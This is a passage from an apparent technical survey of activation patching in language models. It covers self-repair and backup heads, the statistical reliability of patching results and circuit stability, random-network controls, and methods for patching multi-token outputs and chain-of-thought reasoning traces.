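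The interventions also differ. Replacing a head's output with one from unrelated text often shortens the residual stream, but giving a neuron its value from a matched statement changed the scale by less than 3% in five of six cases. Gong and colleagues' results also suggest that normalization plays a minor part on IOI. When they held the scale fixed, the backup heads' effects still grew about 80% as much, and the AUC rose to 0.983.

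Varying doses could explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda saw, since resampling from random text gives every token a different, unknown dose. Nobody has tested this explanation on ordinary text. The 81 directions came from one task with a single-token answer, and the researchers selected them because their output weights favour or suppress words such as "true" and "false". A rule that holds for these directions may not hold for the thousands of neurons that respond when someone ablates a head on web text.

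### Layers that correct each other without an ablation

*LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) gives further evidence that compensation can be part of ordinary processing. In five of the seven model families studied, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tended to add a vector to the residual stream that partly opposed the one added by the previous layer, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. This happened mostly in the first two-thirds of the network, and not between layers further apart.

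To test whether one layer was responding to the other, they scaled the earlier layer's output. Doubling it made the next layer oppose it more, in a close to linear relation. When they removed the output entirely, the next layer often wrote a vector in a similar direction, partly replacing the missing output. The next layer cancelled the earlier layer's contribution almost completely along some directions and reinforced it along others.

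Patrawala and colleagues suggest that one layer adds several candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit the context, though they did not test this. Layer correction cannot explain all self-repair, because it was absent from GPT-2, the model family in which researchers first found backup heads.

### Self-repair and model size

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, compared self-repair in six Pythia models with between 410 million and 12 billion parameters. They zeroed the heads that retrieve the right name in IOI sentences and divided the result into four parts:

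loss in logit difference = direct loss − reduced suppression − backup response − normalization

In GPT-2 XL, ablating the ten most important retrieval heads produced 0.97 logits of repair. Reduced copy suppression accounted for 0.32 of this, the net response of all other heads and MLP blocks for 0.51, and normalization for most of the rest.

Self-repair varied greatly across the Pythia models. When an ablation directly removed 0.5 from the logit difference, the smallest model's logit difference ended up 0.05 higher than before, while the largest model's fell by 0.38. One reason is that the smallest model had more suppression to release. Its copy-suppression heads lowered the clean logit difference by about 1.1, compared with 0.2 in the largest.

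Backup heads still reduced the damage from ablation in the 12-billion-parameter model. When Gupta and colleagues held 34 of them at their clean outputs, the damage from a larger ablation rose from 0.58 to 0.88. But the attention heads' net response was only 0.07, possibly because other heads changed in the opposite direction.

The trend with size was similar when they reduced the precision of the retrieval heads' weights to 4 bits, which leaves the heads active. The share of the direct loss that reached the output rose from 55% in the smallest model to 91% in the largest. These results all come from one task. Size is also unlikely to be the only factor, since McGrath and colleagues found strong compensation for whole attention blocks in a 7-billion-parameter model.

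### Recovery from corrupted input

A model can also give the right answer after an experimenter corrupts its prompt. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained small attention-only transformers only on clean number sequences, then tested them on sequences with some numbers removed or replaced. The models often still predicted the right number. Ablating up to all eight heads in any one layer changed accuracy little on average.

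Garg and Beck then patched clean activations into the corrupted runs. In the first layer of a ten-layer model, patching the corrupted positions had about 20 times as much effect as patching the intact ones. By the fourth or fifth layer, patching the intact positions had more effect, and in late layers almost all the effect was at the last position. They found the same progression in pretrained models with up to 32 billion parameters.

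As with the sweep over "Paris" and "Rome", much of this pattern would appear in any model, whether or not it recovers. Garg and Beck treat recovery from corrupted input as related to self-repair but distinct from it. In patching experiments, changing a few tokens may not remove the information an experimenter meant to remove, because the model can recover it from the rest of the prompt.

### How to read a small ablation effect

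When ablating a component changes the output little, the component may be irrelevant to the prompts, or later components may have compensated for its loss. For components that write directly to the answer, comparing the ablation effect with direct logit attribution is a quick first check. If a head has a large direct contribution but a small ablation effect, self-repair or erasure is likely.

The next step is to repeat the ablation while holding later components at their clean outputs. If the damage grows, those components were compensating. Releasing them one group at a time shows which ones compensate, and holding the normalization scale fixed shows how much of the compensation came from changes in that scale. A compensating component's contribution in the clean run helps distinguish the two cases in the toy model. If the contribution was negative and moved towards zero after the ablation,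 the ablation reduced erasure. If it was near zero or positive and grew, the component took over part of the ablated component's function.

Self-repair is less of a problem when the goal is only to find which components belong in a circuit. Rushing and Nanda argue that a few components usually matter far more than the rest, so partial repair rarely changes which ones stand out, although it can change whether a borderline component is counted as part of the circuit. They recommend avoiding zero ablation and using path patching where possible.

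The right measure also depends on the question. The ablation effect with all compensation included is useful to an engineer who wants to delete a head to save memory, but it can badly mislead a researcher who wants to know what the head does on ordinary prompts.

### Why models might self-repair

Wang and colleagues suggested that backup heads arise from dropout, which rewards redundancy. McGrath and colleagues found self-repair in a model trained without dropout, so dropout cannot be necessary, though it might still strengthen the effect. They conjecture, without direct evidence, that training itself may sometimes break a component, which would reward networks that can compensate for the loss.

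Rushing and Nanda discuss a different idea, the *iterative inference hypothesis*. On this view, the residual stream holds a draft of the prediction, and each layer updates it to reduce the remaining error. Several heads can copy names, and the first one to do so also signals that the task is complete. Ablating that head removes the signal, so a later head does the copying.

Some of their evidence fits this explanation. Backup heads copy names on other text, and they start copying on IOI prompts if they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read. Some heads also write less when the experimenter adds the heads' own output to their input. But Rushing and Nanda saw no sign of self-repair for previous token and induction heads, and S-inhibition heads belong to a specialized circuit that would be hard to repeat in every layer.

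Self-repair may also be a side effect of mechanisms that serve other purposes. Normalization rescales the residual stream whether or not a head has been ablated. Copy suppression improves ordinary predictions, perhaps by discouraging simple repetition or making the model less overconfident. McDougall and colleagues found that removing head 10.7's direct effect changed GPT-2 small from slightly overconfident to slightly underconfident.

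Gupta and colleagues propose a related explanation for the difference between small and large models. In the four smaller Pythia models, the preference for the right name rises above its final level in the middle layers and then falls. In the two largest, this preference peaks at the output. Smaller models may therefore need suppression to correct the overshoot, and an ablation releases that suppression. The overshoot and the suppression broadly rose and fell together during training, but the researchers did not intervene on either one.

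## How reliable patching results are across prompts and runs

The studies of self-repair found that the effect of a patch or an ablation can differ greatly between prompts. An average over 100 prompts is therefore an estimate, and repeating the experiment on a different 100 prompts will give a somewhat different number.

| What changes | Example | How to measure its influence |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Another 100 sentences from the same templates | An interval over prompts |
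| Replacement inputs | A different random sentence supplies the patched activations | Several draws for each prompt |
| Analysis settings | Another ablation rule, measure or cut-off | Repeat the analysis with each setting |
| Template or task | The same task in different words | Test on templates that the search did not use |

The usual confidence interval covers the first row and sometimes the second. It gives no protection against the other two.

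### Intervals for an average effect

Suppose a patch has a mean effect of 0.12 over 100 prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard error of the mean is 0.5 / √100 = 0.05, so the 95% interval is

0.12 ± 1.96 × 0.05, or about 0.02 to 0.22

The average effect on such prompts is probably positive, but its size is very uncertain. The interval describes only the average. If the effects on individual prompts follow a bell curve, this patch lowers the score on about 40% of them.

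The formula assumes that the prompts are independent, which is doubtful when many share a template. Suppose the 100 prompts come from 10 templates, with 10 prompts each, and the effects on two prompts from the same template have a correlation of 0.3. The variance of the mean is then 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times as large, and the interval widens to about −0.07 to 0.31.

A *bootstrap* gives an interval when there is no simple formula, as with a ratio of averages. The experimenter draws 100 prompts from the original 100 with replacement, recalculates the result, and repeats this many times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. If prompts share templates, resampling whole templates is safer.

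Random replacement inputs add a second source of noise. With n prompts and m independent replacements for each, the variance of the mean is

variance between prompts / n + variance between replacements / (n × m)

More replacements reduce only the second term. If every prompt receives the same replacement value, such as a mean activation, any error in that value affects all the prompts, and adding prompts doesn't remove it.

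Two heads are best compared by patching both on the same prompts and analysing the paired differences. If each head's effect has a standard deviation of 0.5 and the two effects have a correlation of 0.8, the differences have a standard deviation of 0.32. Testing the heads on separate sets of prompts would more than double the standard error of the comparison.

### Testing many components at once

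Zhang and Nanda flagged heads whose effects were at least two standard deviations from the mean of all heads. If the effects were normally distributed, about 4.6% would lie that far out, so the rule would flag about 7 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads even if none stood out. The rule worked well on IOI, but it measures how unusual a head's effect is compared with the others and doesn't account for the uncertainty in each effect.

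Testing each head separately against zero has a similar problem. At the 5% level, 144 heads with no effect would produce about 7 false positives on average, and GPT-2 small's 32,491 connections would produce about 1,600. The *Bonferroni correction* divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 144 heads, an effect must then be at least about 3.6 standard errors from zero to count as significant. The effect of 0.12 in the example is 2.4 standard errors away, so it would fail. With the same mean and standard deviation, it would need about 223 prompts to pass.

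The Bonferroni correction limits the chance of even one false positive, which is strict for an exploratory sweep. A researcher can instead control the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of false positives among the flagged components. Neither correction shows that an effect is large enough to matter, because almost every component has some tiny effect and nearly all of them would be flagged with enough prompts.

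Selecting components for their large measured effects also exaggerates those effects. The head with the largest of 144 noisy estimates probably ranks first partly by chance, so its measured effect will tend to be smaller on new prompts. Choosing components on one set of prompts and measuring their effects on a held-out set corrects for this.

### How much a circuit changes with the sample

A circuit is a list of connections, so it is harder to summarize with an interval. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* reports how much that list changes. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation across prompts of the exact effect of patching a connection was typically about half the mean. For the gradient estimates from edge attribution patching, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

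Averaging over many prompts reduces this noise. However, turning scores into a circuit requires a cut-off, and a connection just above it in one sample may fall just below it in the next. The researchers repeated the search with EAP-IG on 100 bootstrap samples, on new prompts from the same generator, and on paraphrases. They used GPT-2 small and two Llama models with 1 billion parameters. They compared circuits using the *Jaccard index*, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number in at least one of them.

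| Change | Mean Jaccard index | Prompts on which circuit and model disagree |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap sample | 0.561 | 44% |
| New prompts | 0.790 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 15% |

Two circuits of equal size with an index of 0.56 share about 72% of their connections. Bootstrap samples gave less stable circuits than new prompts, which is surprising because a new sample of the same size should be about as noisy. The paraphrases covered only two of the three tasks, so the rows are not strictly comparable.

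Analysis settings had even larger effects. On the greater-than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one setting gave a circuit of 28 connections and another gave one of 10, with only three in common. Yet the two circuits disagreed with the model about equally often, on 19% and 20% of prompts. This is possible because several circuits can reproduce the same behaviour, as Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. The IOI circuits in this model also overlapped very little, but this is less troubling because they all failed to reproduce the model's behaviour well, disagreeing with it on at least 69% of prompts.

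The paper tentatively suggests calling a circuit stable if its mean Jaccard index is above 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. The index counts every connection equally, so it could be low even if the strong connections are stable and only the weak ones vary between samples.

### Consistency, necessity and specificity

Li and Subramani asked whether a circuit recurs across the prompts of one task and whether it differs from the circuits of other tasks. They studied two Gemma 2 models, two Llama 3.2 models and Qwen3 4B on six tasks: addition, Boolean logic, IOI, a multiple-choice question about the colours of objects, and two sets of science exam questions. They scored either whole components (heads and MLP blocks) or individual MLP neurons, using EAP-IG and relevance patching (RelP), which changes how the gradient passes back through nonlinear steps.

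For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they took the highest-scoring 10% of units as that prompt's circuit. The task's circuit contains every unit that appears in at least half of these. They then calculated three quantities, using 200 held-out prompts for the ablations:

- *Consistency* is the average share of a prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit.
- *Necessity* is the accuracy after ablating a random control set minus the accuracy after ablating the circuit, divided by the model's normal accuracy. The control comes from outside the circuit and should match its size and mix of components. If normal accuracy is 90%, and it falls to 80% without the control set and 35% without the circuit, necessity is (80 − 35) / 90 = 0.5.
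- The *specificity gap* is the drop in accuracy from ablating a task's own circuit minus the average drop from ablating the other five tasks' circuits.

Li and Subramani used zero ablation for their main results and repeated the tests with mean ablation. The table gives the median consistency and the average of the other two quantities.

| Units and method | Consistency | Necessity (zero / mean) | Specificity gap in points (zero / mean) |
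|---|---|---|---|
| Components, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.56 / 0.59 | 0.7 / 1.6 |
| Components, RelP | 78.4% | 0.11 / 0.14 | 5.4 / 6.9 |
| Neurons, EAP-IG | 3.9% | 0.49 / 0.49 | 29.4 / 36.1 |
| Neurons, RelP | 4.5% | 0.50 / 0.45 | 26.8 / 30.7 |

Circuits made of components were consistent across prompts but hardly specific to their task. With EAP-IG, ablating another task's circuit hurt performance almost as much as ablating the task's own circuit. Circuits made of neurons were much more specific, but few of the same neurons appeared from prompt to prompt. Zero and mean ablation gave similar results, and for components the accuracy drops under the two methods had a correlation of 0.97.

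The contents of the circuits explain much of this. In Gemma 2 2B, the EAP-IG circuit for addition contains about 24 of the model's 26 MLP blocks. A circuit that includes nearly every MLP block will be stable whatever the task, and removing it will damage performance on almost any task. Too few MLP blocks also remain outside the circuit for a properly matched control, which may inflate the necessity score.

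The scoring method changed the circuits more than the task did. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average Jaccard index of 0.56, while EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task had an index of 0.23. Someone who compared an EAP-IG circuit for one task with a RelP circuit for another could easily mistake a difference between methods for a difference between tasks.

The units that recur across IOI prompts may not be the ones that produce the behaviour. Li and Subramani ablated the 256 sparse autoencoder features that recurred across IOI prompts in Gemma 2 2B, and accuracy stayed at 100%. When they instead ablated each prompt's own highest-scoring features, the log-probability of the right name fell by 12 to 20. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ between prompts.

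These results come from models with at most 4 billion parameters and from tasks with short answers. A lack of specificity may also occur because the model uses the same components for many tasks, not because the method is wrong.

### Random networks and random circuits as controls

In 2009, Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Parts of its brain seemed to respond because a standard analysis tested many locations without correcting for the number of tests. Méloux and colleagues collect similar false discoveries in AI, where saliency maps, sparse autoencoders, circuit searches and other methods have produced plausible explanations of networks with random weights.

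They propose running the same analysis on many randomized copies of the network and calculating

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high as the trained network) / (1 + number of copies)

With 20 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048.

Their own experiments test *probes*, simple models trained to predict a property from a network's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomly initialized copies. For parts of speech, only probes on the middle layers did better than those on the random copies. Random layers pass on much of the information in the words themselves, so a probe can succeed even if the network has learned nothing.

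Patching needs a more careful control than a network with random weights. Such a network usually can't do the task, so its clean and corrupted runs differ little and the denominator of the normalized effect is near zero. Méloux and colleagues also suggest milder controls, such as reinitializing one block, randomly rotating the residual stream, or using a checkpoint from partway through training. Each tests a different claim, so researchers should state which one they used.

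Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, keep the trained network and use random circuits as controls. They first apply three strict tests to six published circuits:

- *Equivalence*: the circuit and the full model should score higher than each other about equally often.
- *Independence*: once the circuit is gone, the remaining network's scores should be unrelated to the full model's.
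- *Minimality*: removing any connection should matter more than removing an irrelevant one. To get irrelevant connections for comparison, they add random paths to the circuit. They apply a Bonferroni correction for the number of connections tested.

Two circuits in transformers compiled from known programs passed all three tests. An induction circuit passed the independence and minimality tests, and a circuit for Python documentation passed only minimality. The IOI and greater-than circuits failed all three. Removing about 20% of the IOI circuit's connections, or half of the greater-than circuit's, left faithfulness roughly unchanged.

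Both circuits were still significantly more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's connections. But when Shi and colleagues used activations from corrupted prompts, knocking out either circuit did more damage than knocking out the entire model. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found the same pattern for the IOI heads. This pattern reflects interactions between the circuit and the rest of the network, so the damage from removing a circuit is a poor measure of its quality by itself.

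A circuit passes the equivalence and independence tests unless the data reveal a problem, so it passes more easily when the dataset is small. Shi and colleagues did not measure how often their tests miss real problems.

### Checking the result before the experiment ends

Researchers often look at results as they arrive and stop once the effect seems clear. An ordinary 95% interval doesn't allow for this. If there is no effect and the researcher checks after each fifth of the data, the chance of at least one significant result is about 14% instead of 5%.

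*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) addresses this with *confidence sequences*, which are intervals that hold at every sample size simultaneously. The simplest version divides the permitted 5% error probability among all possible sample sizes. For a score between 0 and 1, the margin after 2,000 prompts is 0.070, compared with 0.030 for the same kind of interval when the sample size is fixed in advance.

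A second version adapts to the spread of the data. For each possible value of the true mean, it tracks a hypothetical gambler who starts with $1 and places bets that would be fair if that value were correct. If the value is correct, the gambler has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching $20, so the method rules out any value whose gambler reaches $20.

Asiaee tested the simple method and the betting method on IOI circuits of 3 to 13 heads in GPT-2 small. The circuits recovered between 95.9% and 97.2% of the gap between the corrupted and clean logit differences. After 2,000 prompts, the margin was about 0.070 with the simple method and 0.005 with betting. Establishing that the 13-head circuit recovers at least 90% of the gap took 1,875 prompts with the simple method and 102 with betting.

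A narrow interval doesn't make the score a better measure of the circuit. Asiaee limits recovery on each prompt to between 0 and 1, which hides any value above 1. Three name mover heads alone recovered 96.4%, probably because their clean outputs already contain the answer.

### Changing the template

Even a precise estimate may hold for only one way of wording the task. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces a separate circuit for every IOI prompt that the model answers correctly. In GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M, these circuits cluster by prompt format. Averaging over formats could therefore produce a circuit that describes none of them well, so it is better to report results for each format as well as the average.

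A stronger test uses prompts on which the proposed explanation predicts failure. The IOI circuit is supposed to suppress the repeated name. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tests this by adding "Mary was happy" before the clause in which John gives the drink, so that both names occur twice. Another version mentions "Mary" three times and "John" twice, so suppressing the most frequent name would give the wrong answer, "John". The circuit and the full model need separate tests on such prompts. If only the full model answers correctly, it is using something outside the circuit. If the circuit also succeeds, its components transfer to the new prompts, but the description of what they do is incomplete.

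*Steerable but Not Decodable* (Nadaf, 2026) studied transfer between templates on a larger scale, with 12 tasks, six models and eight templates per task. Nadaf made *function vectors* by subtracting the average activation on prompts without examples from the average on prompts with worked examples. Adding such a vector to the residual stream can make the model do the task without examples.

Vectors that worked well on their own template usually worked on others. In Llama-3.1-8B, switching to a new template lowered accuracy on antonyms, plurals and past tenses by less than 10 points, while English-to-Spanish translation fell the most, by 17.6 points. When patching, restoring the residual stream at certain layers recovered the full effect for tasks with strong steering, but the hardest tasks showed no recovery at any layer.

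As in causal tracing, full recovery from patching a whole residual stream is weak evidence of a precise location. The steering accuracies are also the highest across many layers and strengths, which can inflate them unless the layer and strength are chosen on separate prompts. A result that transfers between templates may not transfer between models. When the task was to name a word's broader category, steering reached 90.2% accuracy in the base Gemma model but only 8.5% in the base Llama model.

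### What a patching paper should report

At a minimum, readers need the following to judge whether a result would hold up:

- the number of prompts and templates, how the researchers chose them, and which prompts they discarded
- the source of the replacement values, and the number of draws if these are random
- the average effect with an interval, the spread across prompts, and whether the interval treats prompts or templates as independent
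- the number of components or connections tested, and either a correction for that number or a statement that the sweep is exploratory
- effects on held-out prompts for any components selected because of their scores
- the rule for stopping, if anyone looked at the results before the end
- a comparison with random components of the same type and number, and with a randomized network if the method trains or searches for its explanation
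- for a circuit, its overlap across bootstrap samples and its effect on at least one unrelated task
- results with at least one other template and one other reasonable choice of settings, including any that change the conclusion

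## Patching long outputs and reasoning traces

Sun (2025) points out in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* that almost all mechanistic interpretability research uses tasks with one-token answers, such as "Paris" or "Mary". *Learn the Effects, Not the Examples* (2026) similarly notes that many methods for replacing worked examples in a prompt with an internal intervention have no standard procedure for answers of several tokens.

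Longer answers cause three problems. The right answer may have two tokens and the wrong one five, so there is no single pair of logits to subtract. The clean and corrupted runs may generate different text, so the tenth generated token in one has no counterpart in the other. And each generated token becomes input to every later step, so changing one token can change all the tokens after it. If a patch makes the model begin with "Let's" instead of "18", the outputs may differ for hundreds of tokens even if the patch directly affected only the first.

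### Scoring a fixed answer

The simplest solution is to choose the answers in advance and feed them to the model instead of having it generate its own, which is called *teacher forcing*. An answer's score is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each conditioned on the prompt and the answer's earlier tokens.

Suppose the right answer is "942", the wrong one is "742", and each digit is a token. A patch raises the probability of "9" as the first digit from 0.1 to 0.6, and "7" has the remaining probability. The later digits don't change.

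| | "9" | "4" after "9" | "2" after "94" | Sum of log-probabilities | Probability of "942" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted run | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.90 | −2.51 | 8.1% |
| Patched run | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.90 | −0.72 | 48.6% |

The sum rises by log 6, or 1.79, the same as the change for the first token alone. Averaging over the three tokens would give 0.60, and averaging over a ten-token answer would give only 0.18 for the same effect. Scoring just the first token works here but would miss a patch that affected only the last digit.

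*Inside VLM Chart Reading* (Niu, Zhu and Che, 2026) subtracts the wrong answer's score from the right answer's and normalizes the difference in the usual way. If "4" and "2" are equally likely after either first digit, the difference is log(0.1/0.9) = −2.20 in the corrupted run and log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41 in the patched run. With a difference of 2.20 in the clean run, the patch recovers (0.41 + 2.20) / 4.40, or 59%, of the gap. A longer answer usually has a lower score because it has more tokens, but this penalty cancels if it is the same in all three runs.

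Niu and colleagues used this measure to study how two vision-language models read values from bar charts. They changed a bar's height by one tick and patched the image positions around its top or along its unchanged body. At the point where the image enters the language model, patching the top recovered 78% and 94% of the gap, while patching the body recovered 33% and 49%. Each condition used 500 questions that both models had answered correctly before patching.

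### Comparing predictions along a fixed text

Another option is to compare the whole distribution at each position of a fixed text. Sun calls this *next-token patching*:

effect = sum over i of KL( P(tᵢ | prompt, right tokens before i) ‖ P′(tᵢ | prompt, right tokens before i) )

P is the model without the patch, and P′ is the model with it. In the digit example, the effect is 0.55 at the first position and zero at the other two, assuming nothing else in their distributions changes.

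The alternative, *joint-token patching*, takes one KL divergence over all possible texts of a given length. This equals a similar sum, but each term averages over the text the unpatched model would write. In the example, the unpatched model starts with "7" nine times in ten, so the joint measure mostly captures changes in what comes after "7". Next-token patching measures only changes in what comes after "9", so it would miss a patch that changes how the model continues a wrong answer. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 2.5 billion possible two-token texts, so researchers have to estimate the joint measure from samples.

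### Generating freely and grading the result

The third option is to generate text from the patched model and grade it. In the digit example, under greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely token, the patch would take the model from never answering "942" to always answering it. Under random sampling, the patch would raise the share of correct answers from about 8% to 49%. With 100 samples, the 49% figure has a standard error of 5 percentage points.

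A better grade for the output doesn't show what the patch transferred. In *Language Defaults Before Content*, Qian and Scherrer (2026) studied sentences that a model translates well in one language direction and badly in the other. They copied the residual stream at the last prompt token from the run in the good direction into the run in the bad direction, then compared the generated translations with reference texts. As a control, they copied the state from a different sentence.

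In 980 cases where the good run translated into English, patching Gemma 3 4B raised the output's similarity to the English reference by about 8 points at layer 15 and 28.5 points at layer 16, whichever sentence the state came from. At that depth, the patch switched the output to English without supplying the sentence's content. A second test used 1,403 cases where both runs had the same target language. At layer 17, the matching state improved the translation by 1.8 points and the state from another sentence made it 2.4 points worse, so content had begun to transfer.

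Free generation takes a lot of compute, which may be why some studies use very few prompts. In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) tested whether the layers that a system prompt changes most are responsible for its effect on the output. They restored those layers to their state without the system prompt and measured the share of output lines that looked like code, using only ten coding questions per model. A model passed if patching the five most changed layers had an effect at least 0.01 larger than patching the five least changed, and 16 of 17 models did. This threshold is small, since one line of a 20-line answer makes up 0.05 of its lines. A larger effect from the most changed layers is also unsurprising because patching them alters the activations more.

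### Patching once or at every token

While generating, a model caches the keys and values from all earlier positions, and each new token attends to them. Patching the output of layer 10 at the last prompt position changes that position's cached keys and values in layer 11 and above, so a single patch can affect every later token. The patch can also change the first generated token, which then becomes part of the model's input.

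A patch to the last layer's output can affect later tokens only through the choice of the first generated token, because no later layer computes keys or values from it.

If the software recomputes the whole text at every step, it has to reapply the patch at the original position each time, or the patch disappears after the first token. A script that always patches the last position will also patch every new token.

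Patching every generated token tests whether the model depends on a component throughout its answer. Zeros, means and steering vectors work for this because they don't require a matching token in another run. Ablating a component only on the prompt leaves it working normally on the generated tokens, so the model may redo the lost computation later. Ablating it at every step prevents this, but any disruption can build up over thousands of tokens.

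To separate the two routes, an experimenter can stop the patched run after, say, 20 tokens and finish the answer under four conditions.

| | Text from the unpatched run | Text from the patched run |
|---|---|---|
| Unpatched keys and values | Baseline | Effect of the new text |
| Patched keys and values | Effect of the stored activations | Both |

The design is the same as in mediation analysis, with the generated text as the mediator.

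### Activations from a chain of thought

A *chain of thought* is the reasoning a model writes before its answer. In *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) tested what the model's activations contain during this reasoning. They gave Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B 1,319 school mathematics problems, asking once for step-by-step reasoning and once for only the answer. They then copied the residual stream from one token of the reasoning into the last prompt position of the answer-only run, and let the model write up to 400 tokens.

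Without patching, the answer-only prompt gave 8.7% accuracy in Llama and 19.8% in Qwen. At least one patch produced the right answer on 99.5% of problems in Llama and 99.7% in Qwen, including nearly all those where the original reasoning had failed. But a problem counts as recovered if any patch works, and a 180-token chain in Llama allows about 2,900 patches. If patches succeeded independently, a 0.2% success rate per patch would be enough to recover 99.7% of problems.

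The success rates of individual patches are more informative. They peaked at 32.7% in layer 17 of Llama and at 35.3% in the final layer of Qwen. A final-layer patch makes the answer begin with whichever token came next in the chain of thought. Typing that token into an unpatched run would have the same effect, so the final-layer successes are not evidence that the copied activation contained a solution.

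Many of the other patches may also have worked by prompting the model to write out its reasoning. The patched Llama was right 62.5% of the time when it wrote out full reasoning and 10.8% of the time when it gave only an answer. Patches from verbs succeeded more often than patches from the numbers in a calculation, and patches from the first quarter of the chain succeeded more often than later ones. Mehrafarin and colleagues conclude that language tokens and early tokens carry more information for solving the problem. But the same pattern would appear if patches from those tokens were more likely to make the model start an explanation.

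Disruption alone doesn't explain the effect. When successful patches were replaced with random vectors of the same length, only 20.7% still worked. This control doesn't rule out that the patches work through the first few words, because a random vector is unlikely to make the model start an explanation.

*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (Mehrafarin and Konstas, 2026) is a follow-up on 25 tasks. On average, 17% of such patches in Llama and 28% in Qwen gave the right answer. For each question, Mehrafarin and Konstas averaged the activations that worked and subtracted half the average of those that failed. They then rotated the last prompt activation towards the result once before generation. Accuracy in Llama rose from 46% to 85%, compared with 69% for a chain of thought, and the answers averaged 19 tokens instead of 197.

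This shows how much one intervention can change a whole answer, but the comparison with chain of thought isn't fair, because sorting the activations required the correct answer and the direction may just encode that answer. A direction averaged over all the questions in a task left accuracy at 46%.

Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, avoided the problem of divergent text by measuring only the token after "The answer is". They copied the output of one attention head at a time from each reasoning token to that position in a run without reasoning. No single head had a meaningful effect, but patching a selected set of heads together moved the prediction towards the one made with reasoning. Activations from a different problem had a weaker effect in the same direction, so part of what the patch transferred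 was not specific to the problem. They used 32 problems and a model with 0.5 billion parameters.

The reverse experiment corrupts the reasoning positions and measures the loss. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, overwrote activations there with values from a run without reasoning, and did the same at randomly chosen other positions. Leaving aside safeguards for very small drops, their index is

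(drop at reasoning positions − drop at other positions) / (sum of the two drops)

where a drop is the fall in the log-probability of a reference answer. Drops of 0.6 and 0.2 give 0.5. The average over layers was 0.082 in Phi-4-mini-reasoning, 0.0065 in the larger Phi-4 and zero in Qwen3-4B.

Sathyanarayanan and colleagues warn that later positions may already have received the relevant information in an earlier layer, so a value can be low even if the model used its reasoning. They set negative values to zero and call a layer active if its average is above zero. With about 20 prompts per model, a single noisy prompt could make a layer count as active.

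Aligning two runs is easier in models that reason in internal vectors instead of words. The models in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?* (2026) always use six such vectors, so an experimenter can patch each step from the same step of another run.

### Resampling sentences and blocking attention to them

Experimenters can also change the reasoning text itself. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) did this in *Thought Anchors* with the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. They chose ten mathematics problems that the model solves 25% to 75% of the time, and kept one correct and one incorrect trace for each. The 20 traces averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens.

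One way to measure a sentence's importance in a reasoning trace is to cut the trace just before it, have the model write 100 new continuations, and compare their final answers with those from 100 continuations that keep the sentence. The model often writes nearly the same sentence again, so the comparison includes only new continuations where the replacement sentence has a different meaning. The sentence's importance is the KL divergence between the two distributions of final answers. Measuring every sentence in a trace of average length takes about 14,000 continuations.

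Sentences that stated a plan or expressed doubt had the most influence. An older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces an answer, ranked calculations highest. One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The right answer is 19, but the model was heading for 20. In sentence 13 it decided to convert the number to decimal first, and the share of correct continuations rose sharply. Forcing an immediate answer didn't reveal this effect because the model hadn't yet done the calculation.

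Bogdan and colleagues also kept the text fixed and blocked all attention to one sentence, in every layer and head, then measured the KL divergence at each later token. Across pairs of sentences, the rank correlation between these effects and those from resampling averaged only 0.20, though it was positive in 19 of the 20 traces. It was 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. The two methods measure different things, since resampling lets the model rewrite the later sentences. Resampling also keeps the activations natural, but it can't show which heads or layers use a sentence.

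Like ablations of single components, both methods can miss redundancy, as when two sentences each lead to the right plan.

### Ablating heads in reasoning models

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, looked for attention heads that appear in a model's circuit only after training for reasoning. They found the circuits with EAP-IG, using the openings of answers from the reasoning model and its base model as contrasting prompts. They then zeroed about five to ten of the new heads throughout generation. The table gives percent accuracy on two years of AIME (a mathematics competition) and two other benchmarks. The TriviaQA heads come from a circuit for factual questions.

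| Model | Heads set to zero | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | None | 30.0 | 26.6 | 66.2 | 18.6 |
| 1.5B | New heads | 26.6 | 16.6 | 59.0 | 17.1 |
| 1.5B | TriviaQA heads | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 7B | None | 40.0 | 43.3 | 81.9 | 35.3 |
| 7B | New heads | 53.3 | 46.6 | 78.3 | 35.8 |
| 7B | TriviaQA heads | 50.0 | 50.0 | 79.5 | 34.3 |

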